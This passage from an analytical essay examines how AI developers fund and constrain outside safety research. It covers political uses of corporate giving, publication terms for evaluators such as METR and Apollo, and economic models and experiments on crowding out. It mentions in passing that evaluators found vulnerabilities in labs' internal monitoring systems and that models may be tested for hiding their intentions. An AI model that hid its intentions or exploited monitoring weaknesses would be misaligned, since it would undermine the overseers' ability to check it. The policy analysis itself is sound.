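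To estimate how much of the giving was political, the team compared it with donations from the companies' political action committees (PACs), which fund election campaigns. A 10% increase in the number of shared issues went with roughly 6.4% more PAC money but only 0.4% more charitable money. If PAC money is entirely political, and charity would respond just as strongly if it were too, then the political share of charity is

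0.040 ÷ 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

By the study's count, this share of the $18 billion that American companies gave in 2014 comes to about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in the two-year election cycle. Other versions of the calculation put the share as high as 15.9%. The result depends on a committee seat increasing the usefulness of PAC money and charitable giving to the same degree. If it increases the usefulness of PAC money twice as much, the estimate doubles to 12.6%. The study covers only giving through foundations, since companies don't have to disclose direct gifts, and it doesn't measure what the companies got in return. Even the highest of these estimates leaves more than four fifths of corporate giving with no such political purpose, though much of it may have had other commercial purposes.

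The second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), matched companies' charitable grants with public comments on rules proposed by US agencies from 2003 to 2016. Agencies have to publish proposed rules and consider these comments. In the year after a donation, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that its donor had also commented on. Their comments were also more similar than those of other pairs commenting on the same rule. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the donor's comment.

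This has two possible explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, which Bertrand and colleagues call "comments for sale", or companies may find nonprofits that already agree with them and pay for the staff time to write a comment. The data can't fully separate the two. The same company and nonprofit wrote more similar comments just after a donation than at other times, which slightly favors the first explanation, but a company might also give just when a nonprofit happens to agree with it. The second can also do harm, because an official who doesn't know about the grant will think that two independent groups reached the same view, when one paid for the other to be heard.

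Safety researchers are in a similar position to these nonprofits because governments ask them for advice. A developer could benefit without changing anyone's mind, by funding people who already sincerely believe that voluntary measures are enough. Those people would then have more time to write to officials than people who believe the opposite. Anthropic's ban on lobbying by its fund wouldn't prevent this, since a research grant is not lobbying. However, the 6.3% and 76% figures are for large American companies in general and don't measure how much of any AI developer's giving is political.

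Anthropic's public political activity complicates the charge that it gives to avoid regulation. It donated to Public First Action, a group that wants AI companies to be more transparent and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Anthropic argues that these policies would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. Its critics could respond, as Gomez of Cohere has argued, that strict rules may protect the leading labs. When Anthropic explained a donation to the group, it also called for tighter controls on chip exports and on "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on a competitor's answers. Both would protect Anthropic's business as well as the national security it cites. This record suggests that Anthropic is not simply trying to avoid rules, though it may still want rules that suit it.

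### What outside evaluators may publish

Developers' motives are uncertain, but their contracts can be quite specific. The clearest published terms are those that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Evaluators, who are not grantees, examine the company's own models and see its secrets, so the company has better reasons to check their reports than to check a theorist's paper. Their terms are most relevant to researchers who want access to a closed model or its internals.

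In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. As of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately asking for strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

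Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

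By October 8, Anthropic's position had softened, according to one of the sources. The article had not yet appeared, so publicity from it can't have caused the change, although the reporters' questions might have. Anthropic published its terms on October 15, and they depend on which of three tiers an evaluator belongs to, as Reuters reported:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier.
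- The second tier gets more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public.
- The third tier has similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee. METR is the only member. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

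Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but can't reveal what the company removed. This right matters because readers who know that evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less. METR already took a similar approach in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report from February 2026. METR had seen five passages that were omitted from the public version, and it tried to mark where private evidence had influenced its conclusions.

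These are good terms for METR, but the first tier doesn't meet Anthropic's own standard. The company says evaluators need expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio doesn't have that freedom to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review, so the first tier may work as a trial period. Caution is also reasonable with a report on biological weapons, but a narrow right to remove dangerous details would be enough.

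In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Faculty may do excellent technical work, but its financial independence is a problem. Accenture already had a partnership with Anthropic to develop Claude-based products for Accenture's clients, so it makes money when businesses adopt the model that Faculty is evaluating.

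OpenAI's November agreements differ by evaluator. Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. A stricter rule covers what employees say in conversation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also lets the company keep a true and embarrassing remark out of the report if Apollo can't verify it.

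Transluce has less freedom because, according to Mowshowitz, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluation team and chooses which employees they can talk to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement confirms that OpenAI will select the staff Apollo speaks to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said publicly that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but they had also worked closely with outside evaluators on the Hugging Face investigation.

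### Choice of topic and the hope of another invitation

A company can influence a report without editing it by choosing what the report covers. METR proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of a single training run, which it acknowledged in a footnote was narrower. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

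Usage terms can unintentionally restrict which topics researchers study. To find out whether a model will help with an attack, a researcher has to ask it to, which may break the rules that protect the public from misuse. Credits are of little use to a researcher who could lose the account for running such a test. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* describes an open letter about this problem, signed by more than 200 researchers in March 2024. They wrote that testers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action, and asked companies for a "safe harbor" for responsible testing.

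The hope of being invited back is harder to write into a contract, but there is unusually direct evidence that it influences evaluators' reports. After the Hugging Face hack, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI. The investigation was planned for two days but took six, over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. METR and Redwood changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They told Reuters that, apart from redactions of nonpublic information, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted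 the report.

METR does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees, though it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies for its research. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, within limits, and gave this as one example of its conflicting incentives. METR can now afford to refuse such donations because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but a university group with one grant and no other source of compute cannot afford to be as strict.

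Other donors can replace a developer's money, but only the developer can give access to its unreleased models. An evaluator therefore depends on the company's goodwill even if it is financially independent. METR has still reported finding new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. This dependence seems to affect tone and emphasis more than the main findings, though outsiders can't check what evaluators chose to leave out.

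OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project avoids most of these problems. OpenAI says it had no influence on how the fund chose its projects. A theorist funded by the project doesn't need OpenAI's permission to enter a building or see a model, and the work involves no OpenAI trade secrets.

A donor that gives up control of selection can't easily steer the work toward its own products or choose people it wants to hire. The arrangement fits well with concern about risk, but also with a desire for a good reputation or for good relations with the British government, whose AI Security Institute runs the fund and also tests advanced models. There is no sign that OpenAI received any favor in return.

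OpenAI did choose which fund to support, and in doing so it also chose a topic. Research in cryptography and game theory is unlikely to produce embarrassing findings about ChatGPT. A similar grant to a fund that audits released products would be stronger evidence that OpenAI is willing to pay for unwelcome results. The AI Safety Fund comes closer to being such a fund, but its donors' own association now manages it.

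Researchers also depend less on any one donor's renewal when there are many donors. Without OpenAI's share, The Alignment Project could have continued on a smaller scale. Its researchers still can't count on another round of funding.

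## Whether a transfer raises the total amount of research

Even a grant delivered in full and on generous terms adds nothing to the total amount of research if the developer cuts its own research by the same amount to provide it. Nobody has measured how often this happens in AI safety. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s, mostly in charity and taxation. Their models don't prove anything about AI developers, and the worked numbers below are invented, but they help show which facts matter.

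The models start from the free-rider problem, in which companies are tempted to let others pay for shared research. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), this temptation probably leads companies to do too little exploratory safety work.

### The neutrality result

In the standard model, each party divides a fixed stock of resources between private use, such as serving customers, and research that everyone can use. Each party takes the others' research as given and picks the split that suits it best. The outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when no party would change its split after seeing what the others chose.

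Suppose a developer has 100 units of resources, an outside group has 60, and one unit buys one unit of research. Each party's payoff is its private use multiplied by the total research of both. Moving a unit from private use to research lowers the first number by one and raises the second by one. Their sum stays the same, so their product is largest when they are equal, and each party wants its private use to equal total research. Both get this when the developer does about 46.7 units of research and the group does about 6.7, which makes total research about 53.3 and leaves each party about 53.3 for private use.

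Both would be better off if they did more research. If the developer did 60 units and the group 20, each would have 40 units left for private use and would benefit from all 80 units of research. Each payoff would rise from about 2,844 to 3,200. But each would be tempted to cut back while the other kept going.

Now the developer gives the group 15 units. The developer has 85 left and does 31.7 units of research, while the group has 75 and does 21.7. The group does 15 more units of research than before and the developer does 15 fewer, so the total is still 53.3.

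Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, proved that this is no accident of the numbers. The proof has four steps:

1. A party that does some research stops adding to it when another unit would be worth just as much in private use. For any given total of research, this condition fixes how much private use the party wants. In the example, it wants an amount equal to the total.
2. The party's own research is whatever remains of its resources after private use.
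3. Adding up over all the parties, total research equals their combined resources minus their combined private use. Private use depends only on the total, by step 1, so nobody's individual resources appear in the equation. In the example, total = 160 − 2 × total, which gives 53.3.
4. A transfer leaves the combined resources unchanged, so the same total still solves the equation. Each party keeps the same private use and absorbs the whole transfer by changing its own research.

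In this model, a gift doesn't raise total research even if the recipient cares much more about research than the donor does. Restricting the gift to research doesn't help either. If the group spends all 15 units on research and keeps up its own 6.7, it reaches the same 21.7. The donor makes the offsetting cut, and no condition on the recipient can prevent that.

Taxes can have the same effect. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the later literature, that contributors cut their own contributions dollar for dollar when a government taxes them a fixed sum and spends the money on the public good. Public computers for safety researchers could therefore add little if developers paid for them through a special tax and treated the results as a substitute for their own work. General taxes come mostly from people who fund no safety research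 and so have no contributions to cut.

### The limits of neutrality

Warr's result holds only if everyone affected by the transfer already does some of the research and the giver loses no more than it was contributing. Ley's *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1996) shows this limit in a two-party diagram. In the example, the developer can give up to 46.7 units, the amount of its own research, without changing the total. If it gives 50, it has no more research to cut and the total rises to 55. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) showed more generally that small transfers among contributors don't change the total, while larger ones do because they change who contributes.

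A self-interested developer wouldn't make that gift of 50, because its payoff would fall from 2,844 to 2,750. In this model, gifts that increase total research leave the giver worse off, so the only gifts it might willingly make are ones that add nothing to the total. A different assumption about productivity changes both conclusions.

### When the recipient gets more from the same resources

Neutrality also requires that every contributor get the same amount of research from each unit of resources, as Cornes and Hartley (2003) note in *Aggregative Public Good Games*. Suppose instead that an outside group gets two units of research from each unit of resources, while a developer gets one. The group spends all 20 of its units on research, producing 40 units of research. The developer has 140 units and the same payoff as before, so it spends 50 on research and keeps 90. The total amount of research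 is 90 units.

If the developer gives away 10 units, the group produces 60, which is 20 more than before. The developer then cuts its own research from 50 to 35, so 15 of the extra units replace its own work and the total rises by five, to 95. The developer also benefits. Total research is higher, and the developer has more left for private use because it now spends 45 units on research, including the gift, instead of 50.

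With equal productivity, the gift would do nothing. The developer would start with 60 units of research and the group with 20. After a gift of 10, they would do 50 and 30, and the total would stay at 80. In general, if the group gets p units of research from each unit of resources, and the developer still does some research of its own, then

change in total research = gift × (p − 1) ÷ 2

A transfer to a group that is less productive than the developer lowers the total amount of research. At p = 0.8, a transfer of 10 lowers it by one unit.

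Buchholz and Konrad (1995), in *Strategic Transfers and Private Provision of Public-Goods*, analyzed this kind of situation as a game in which two parties first make transfers and then choose their contributions. They found that the less productive party has an incentive to make large unconditional gifts, and that the typical outcome is full specialization. The table continues the example to show why a developer might specialize fully.

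| Gift | Developer's own research | Group's research | Total research | Developer's private use | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 35 | 60 | 95 | 95 | 9,025 |
| 33.3 | 0 | 106.7 | 106.7 | 106.7 | 11,378 |
| 60 | 0 | 160 | 160 | 80 | 12,800 |

Each of the first 33.3 units of the gift adds only half a unit of research, because the developer is cutting its own work. After that, it has none left to cut, and each further unit adds two units of research. A gift of 60 gives the developer its highest payoff. If the example resembled reality, the effects of small gifts would be a poor basis for predicting the effects of large ones.

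This example probably isn't very realistic. A gift of 60 would give the group four times its original resources, and few university teams could grow that much without hiring less suitable people or starting weaker projects. A developer also needs its own safety staff to apply outside methods to its models, some of which nobody else may see.

Despite these objections, the basic argument for gifts still holds wherever outsiders are more productive per dollar. A graduate fellowship from OpenAI cost $150,000, including research expenses, and Karpf's figure for an entry-level job at Anthropic was about $400,000, excluding compute. The money for one such job would pay for about 2.7 fellowships. If a fellow did three quarters as much useful theory as the employee, the fellowships would produce twice as much for the same money. The three quarters is a guess, and nobody seems to have a good estimate.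 For large training runs, the developer's engineers and software probably give it the advantage, so the formula could easily give a negative result.

Donating compute can raise the total amount of research even when neither side is more skilled. If a chip-hour costs the developer half what the group would pay a cloud company, 10 units of the developer's resources buy the group 20 units of research. This is a better economic argument for donating compute than the claim that outsiders would use it more skillfully, but it depends on what else the developer could do with the chips.

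### Givers that do no safety research

A chip maker or cloud company with no comparable research has none of its own to cut, so its gift to researchers should raise the total, although other parties may cut their own research in response. In the equal-productivity example, the total is 80. If a chip maker gives the group 10 units, the developer sees that more research is available and cuts its own from 60 to 55. The total rises to 85, so half of the gift is additional.

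With many contributors, an outside gift may raise total research by much less. Cornes and Hartley analyze a case in which each contributor, acting alone, would put half of any extra resources into the public good. An extra dollar given to a group of ten such contributors adds about nine cents to the public good, and a dollar given to a group of a hundred adds about one cent. The total rises so little because each recipient spends some of the gift privately and everyone contributes less when others contribute more.

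I would be a mistake to apply those figures directly to AI grants.

A small university team with no money of its own has no research funding to withdraw when it receives a grant, and the grant agreement usually stops the team from spending the money on something else. There are also few developers, and they are unlikely to watch each outside grant closely enough to respond to it.

Pooled funds have a further advantage in the model. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler that several parties who contribute nothing can all gain by giving to one that does contribute. For example, suppose a research institute has 160 units and does 80 units of research, while five cloud companies have 40 units each and do none. All have the same payoff as before. If one company gives the institute one unit, total research rises by half a unit and the company's payoff falls from 3,200 to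 about 3,140. If all five give one unit, the total rises by 2.5 units and each company's payoff rises to about 3,218. No company would give alone, but all five would sign an agreement to give together. A fund with several corporate backers, such as The Alignment Project, could work partly for this reason, provided that each backer's gift depends on the others'.

### Idle chips

A gift of chips that would otherwise sit idle takes nothing from the developer's own research or its customers. In the equal-productivity example, lending 10 idle units has the same effect as the chip maker's gift. The developer still has its 140 units, but it cuts its own research by five units because more outside research is available, so the total rises from 80 to 85. If it doesn't cut its own research, the total rises to 90.

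However, a developer with a large block of spare chips can now apparently rent it to a rival, so giving it away means losing the rent. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing showing that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in data centers that SpaceX also uses to train its own Grok models. By October, the payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

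Anthropic is a buyer in this market. Gan cites the company's statements that its compute forms "a single, fungible pool" and that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so capacity is likely to be free only in short gaps between jobs.

Idle capacity could become much more common if demand is lower than expected. Anthropic has to book much of its compute years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use (*What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, The Indian Express, 2026). *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) puts the company's agreements at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel. In a slump, other developers would probably have spare chips too, and rental prices would fall. Donating compute would then cost a company little and be more likely to add to the total amount of research, though the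 company might have less cash to give.

### When the giver gets something back

The standard model assumes that a contributor cares about the total amount of research and not about who does it. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) drops this assumption and allows that people may also give because of social pressure, guilt or the "warm glow" of having given. Someone who values the act of giving won't cut their own contribution by the full amount that others add, so neutrality can fail.

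A company might be similarly attached to its own safety team because the team helps it recruit or reassures customers. If the developer in the equal-productivity example refused to cut its own research below 60 units, a gift of 10 would have to come from its private use. Total research would rise from 80 to 90 units, so the whole gift would be additional.

Private benefits can also have the opposite effect. Suppose every unit of in-house research returns a fifth of a unit to the developer, say because it also improves the product. The developer then does more research, and the total before any gift is 97.5 rather than 80. Sacks (2021) finds a similar pattern in a model of goods such as open-source software, where private benefits to contributors reduce free riding. But a gift of 10 moves resources from research that returns some of them to the developer to research that doesn't, and the total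 falls slightly, to 96.25.

Both effects seem plausible for AI developers. A company that advertises the size of its safety team has a reason to avoid shrinking the team when it makes grants. A company whose safety work mainly improves its product would lose some of that benefit by paying a university to do the work instead. The loss is smallest for work with little commercial value, which is also the work the company is least likely to do itself.

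### Different kinds of research

Some kinds of safety research can't substitute for others. A proof in complexity theory, for example, doesn't replace a test of whether a model hides its intentions, so a developer that funds the proof may have no reason to cancel the test.

*Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung 2024) models people who care most about different public goods. Each contributes to a favorite cause, so they free-ride on each other much less. This may help explain why older studies of charity, which Chung cites, found that an extra dollar of government money reduced private giving by only 5 to 28 cents. Those figures describe how donors react to a government. A developer that makes a grant decides on both the grant and its own research at once, so it may substitute one for the other more directly.

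A gift can even increase the giver's own research if that research complements the recipient's. Suppose each experiment needs one new theoretical idea. An outside group with 20 units produces 20 ideas, so a developer with 140 units runs 20 experiments. If the developer gives the group 10 units, the group produces 30 ideas, and the developer's best choice is now to run 30 experiments. Combined research rises from 40 units to 60. Economists call this crowding in. OpenAI's support for theory could work this way if the theorists produce methods that its own staff want to try on large models.

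A funder that supports several subjects can undo some of this separation. Suppose a developer pays only for experiments, a university pays only for theory, and a foundation pays for both. When the developer moves money to the university, the foundation can shift the same amount from theory to experiments. Faias and colleagues explain that neutrality can still hold in this case because the foundation links the two groups. Several philanthropic funders do support more than one area of AI safety, but they could offset a transfer only if they noticed it and were willing to move their money.

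### How well the model fits AI developers

Two of the standard assumptions fit fairly well. Published safety research is close to a public good, and a developer chooses between research and private uses of the same chips. The assumptions that costs are equal and that research is interchangeable fit badly. It is also hard to believe that a developer adjusts its research in response to every outside grant when the grants are so small.

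Ordinary budgeting is a more likely cause of crowding out. If a company pays for grants from a fixed safety budget, each grant leaves less money for in-house work, and total research rises only if the recipient is more productive than the company. The compulsory safety share that Lifland and colleagues propose would have the same effect on a company that was only just meeting it, because donations would count toward the requirement. A company that pays for grants from its marketing or recruitment budget would be less likely to cut research.

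Parties may also misjudge how much the others can contribute. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors don't know each other's circumstances, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one. Their model describes AI developers better than one in which everyone knows everyone's budget.

The standard model also assumes that private use of resources doesn't harm others, a weakness that matters more for safety than for charity. In Gan's model, labs race for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe, so each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. In the example with a more productive outside group, a gift of 10 increased the developer's private use from 90 to 95. If the developer spent those five units on making models more capable, the gift would have led to both more safety research and faster capability progress. The rise in total research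 would then make the world safer only if its effect outweighed that of the faster progress.

### What data would measure crowding out

Economists have tested neutrality outside the laboratory by comparing groups in which resources are distributed differently. Brunner (1997), in *An Empirical Test of Neutrality and the Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, compared donations to American public radio stations with the spread of incomes in their listening areas. If neutrality holds, that spread shouldn't affect donations once other differences are taken into account. Brunner found that donations were higher where incomes were more unequal, which is evidence against neutrality.

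AI has only a handful of frontier developers, so a similar comparison would be weak. A researcher could instead follow each developer over time, using quarterly figures for its in-house safety research by subject, its outside gifts and the budget that paid for them. Developers that made no gift in the same period would show how in-house research was changing without one. The study would have to measure the amount of research as well as spending. In the example with the more productive group, the developer gave 10 units and cut its own work by 15, so crowding out measured by spending was 150% of the gift, even though total research rose.

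Most of these figures don't exist. Anthropic's draft share-sale filing did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company's estimate that 6% of research compute went to safety covers only one week. Even with regularly published figures, the effect of a typical grant might be too small to detect. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If half of that went to research and 6% of the research compute went to safety, safety compute cost about $270 million. Cutting that by $7.5 million, the size of OpenAI's grant, would lower the share from 6% to about 5.8%, but so could a one-month delay in starting a large experiment.

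The effect on recipients would be easier to measure. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted teams, and the UK AI Security Institute could ask all of them a year later how much of the proposed work they had done and who had paid for it. If 14 of the 41 had gone ahead with other money, roughly 20 of the 60 funded projects would probably have happened anyway. The true number could be higher, because the reviewers presumably chose the stronger proposals, which would have had a better chance with other funders. The institute would also need to find out whether those other funders spent the money they saved on different safety projects.

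## What experiments show about transfers, pledges and matching

In laboratory experiments, economists pay people to play a game about a public good, allow transfers or pledges in some groups but not others, and compare the results. Nobody can make the same comparison for a real year of AI safety funding, because the year can't be rerun without the grants. Most of the players were students or members of the public playing for small sums, so their choices are only indirect evidence about AI developers.

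### How the game works

In a typical public goods game, four players each start with 100 tokens, which they can exchange for money at the end. Each privately decides how many to put into a shared account and keeps the rest. For every token in the account, each player receives 0.4 tokens, whoever contributed it. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 100 tokens. If all four contribute everything, the account holds 400 tokens and each player gets 160. If three contribute everything and the fourth keeps all 100 tokens, the fourth ends with 220 and the others with 120 each. Players get back only 0.4 tokens for each one they contribute, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing.

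Real players are more generous, at least at first. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier laboratory results in which people who played a single round contributed about half their money on average, but contributions fell towards zero over repeated rounds. Contributions would probably fall even without gifts, so an experiment on gifts needs a comparison group that plays for equally long without them.

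### Gifts that producers share equally

The experiments most similar to donating compute add four people who benefit from the shared account but can't contribute to it. They can only send tokens to the four people who can. Economists call the two groups outsiders and insiders, but "donors" and "producers" are clearer here, since outside researchers would be among the insiders. A chip maker that does no safety research resembles the donors fairly closely, while a developer resembles them less because it also does research.

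Blanco, Haller and Walker (2016), in *Provision of environmental public goods*, ran this game with 208 people at the University of Innsbruck, in 26 groups of eight. Everyone started each round with 100 tokens, and each contributed token paid 0.4 to all eight players, so it created 3.2 tokens of benefit in total. For five rounds the donors only watched. Each group then played ten more rounds under one of three rules:

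- In the comparison groups, the donors went on watching.
- In the gift groups, donors could send tokens before the producers decided what to contribute. The four producers split the tokens equally.
- In the matching groups, donors put tokens into a fund, which paid out one token for each token the producers contributed until it ran out. The producers split these payments equally too, and any unused money went back to the donors.

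In the first round with transfers, donors offered 30% of their tokens in the gift groups and 38% in the matching groups. But over the ten rounds, producers contributed an average of 14.5% of their tokens in the gift groups and 13.9% in the matching groups, compared with 24.6% in groups where donors could not make transfers. Donors gradually stopped offering tokens, and by the last round about two thirds offered nothing.

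The data don't establish that this was crowding out. Producers who were offered more contributed slightly more, by about a third of a token for each token offered. If the offers caused this response, donors who together sent one token to each of the four producers would have raised total contributions by about 1.3 tokens. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four donors, so as a group they would have got back about 2.1 of the 4 tokens they had sent. They would then have lost tokens by giving, which may help explain why they stopped.

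It is still unclear why contributions were low. Blanco and colleagues tested two other explanations, but their results supported neither. Producers might have resented having worked for the donors' benefit during the first five rounds, but contributions were about as low when 48 other people played a version with gifts from the start. Producers might also have been punishing donors who gave less than expected, but contributions didn't depend significantly on the gap between expected and actual gifts.

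The size of the fall is also uncertain. The groups were few and varied widely, and the fall in the gift groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time). Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023), in *Donations to increase productivity in public good production*, ran a similar one-round comparison online. Producers contributed 38.3% of their tokens when donors could send gifts and 38.9% when they couldn't. With a higher return on contributions, the figures were 35.5% and 40.5%. Neither difference was significant. The two experiments are fairly good evidence that equally shared gifts don't increase contributions, but weak evidence that they reduce them.

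The closest equivalent for a developer would be a cluster that several universities share equally, whatever each does with it. Each university would get the same number of chip-hours next year even if it did no shared research this year.

### Rewarding effort

A gift can instead depend on what each producer contributes. *Experimental evidence on sharing rules and additionality in transfer payments* (Blanco, Struwe and Walker, 2020) tested this with 1,032 people in 129 groups, using the same tokens and the same five opening rounds.

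In one arrangement, each producer received a share of the donors' gifts in proportion to its contribution. Suppose donors send 100 tokens and each of the four producers contributes 25. Each then receives 25 tokens of the gift. If one producer contributes 35 and the others still contribute 25, that producer provides 35 of the 110 tokens in the account and receives about 31.8 tokens of the gift. For the extra 10 tokens, it gets back about 6.8 from the gift and 4 from the account, or 10.8 in total, so even a selfish producer gains by contributing more. If the producers split the gift equally, it gets back only 4 tokens for the extra 10.

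Compared with an equal split, sharing by contribution raised producers' contributions by 10.5 percentage points of their tokens and donors' giving by 7.3 points. Blanco and colleagues then let donors see what each producer had contributed and decide whom to reward. This raised contributions by 14.6 points over an equal split. Donors sent the top contributor in a group about 40 tokens more than the lowest. The gains from the two arrangements did not differ significantly.

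In the experiment, a fixed rule worked about as well as letting donors choose whom to reward, and the donors didn't need to see any individual's work. This is useful for AI safety funding because a developer that chooses whom to reward also gains influence over the research. A fund could let independent reviewers divide a donated stock of compute according to what each team had produced, while the donor saw only the total. Measuring each team's contribution would be harder than counting contributed tokens, because a team that spends a year showing that a promising method fails may have contributed more than one that publishes three minor papers.

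Every group in the 2020 experiment had transfers, so both gains are measured against an equal split. They show that how a gift is divided matters a lot, but they don't directly measure how much a well-designed gift adds compared with no gift.

### Paying only for extra work

The 2020 experiment also tested a condition relevant to concerns about additionality. In some groups, producers received the gifts only if their total contributions exceeded their own average from the first five rounds. Otherwise the donors got their money back.

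The condition did not raise contributions. They were 1.3 points lower than without it under an equal split and 2.9 points lower under sharing by contribution, but neither difference was significant. The condition did reduce the donors' gifts to producers. With an equal split, gifts fell from 12.4% to 6.5% of the donors' tokens, for about the same amount of public good. With sharing by contribution, they fell from 15.4% to 10.6%, but this difference was only weakly significant.

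Missing the target may also have discouraged some groups. In groups whose contributions had fallen since the opening rounds, producers contributed even less after failing to qualify. A developer might save money in a similar way by paying a university only for safety research beyond last year's level, but a team that missed the target because of one failed experiment could lose the support it needed to recover.

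### Gifts that make work more productive

In the experiments so far, gifts were payments to producers, who could not put the donated tokens into the shared account. But compute can make an hour of a researcher's work produce more. Struwe and her co-authors designed their 2023 experiment around gifts that raise productivity, such as equipment and training. They recruited 1,280 people in Britain, who played a single round online.

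Each contributed token initially paid 0.4 tokens to everyone, and the donors could raise this return to 0.8. In some groups, the return rose only if the donors gave at least 100 tokens between them, a quarter of what they had. If they gave less, it stayed at 0.4 and they got their tokens back. In other groups, the return rose gradually with each token they gave. Donors reached the maximum return in 35 of 40 groups with the threshold and 27 of 40 without it. A clear minimum and a refund seem to have helped donors coordinate, and a fund for a shared training cluster could use the same rule.

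Producers hardly responded. They contributed 42.1% of their tokens in threshold groups that reached the higher return, which was not significantly different from the 35.5% in groups where the return was 0.8 from the start and gifts were simply cash. But producers also contributed about the same whether the fixed return was 0.4 or 0.8, although many earlier experiments found that a higher return raises contributions. A single online round may therefore be a poor test of how people respond to better opportunities.

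More importantly, the gifts could be worthwhile even if producers didn't change their behavior, because each contributed token now produced twice as much. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, donors ended with about 162 tokens when there were no gifts and the return was 0.4. Donors who could only send cash ended with about 131, because they gave away 30 tokens and got almost nothing extra from the account. Donors in the threshold groups ended with about 205, even after paying for the improvement.

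The doubling was a rule of the game, so it isn't evidence about the effect of donated equipment. If extra chips double what a safety team can find out, a developer can benefit from donating them even if the team works no harder. But if the team mainly lacks an engineer, the chips may change very little.

The table gives the main comparisons from the three experiments. Changes are in percentage points of the producers' tokens.

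| Experiment | Arrangement | Compared with | Change in contributions | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues, 2016 | Gift, split equally | No transfers | −10.1 | Yes |
| Blanco and colleagues, 2016 | Capped match, split equally | No transfers | −10.7 | Yes |
| Blanco and colleagues, 2020 | Gift, shared by contribution | Gift, split equally | +10.5 | Yes |
| Blanco and colleagues, 2020 | Donors choose whom to reward | Gift, split equally | +14.6 | Yes |
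| Blanco and colleagues, 2020 | Equal split, paid only for extra provision | Equal split without the condition | −1.3 | No |
| Blanco and colleagues, 2020 | Shared by contribution, paid only for extra provision | Same sharing without the condition | −2.9 | No |
| Struwe and colleagues, 2023 | Gift, split equally, return of 0.4 | No transfers | −0.6 | No |
| Struwe and colleagues, 2023 | Gifts that raised the return to 0.8 (threshold) | Return of 0.8 from the start, gifts as cash | +6.6 | No |

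### Matching offers

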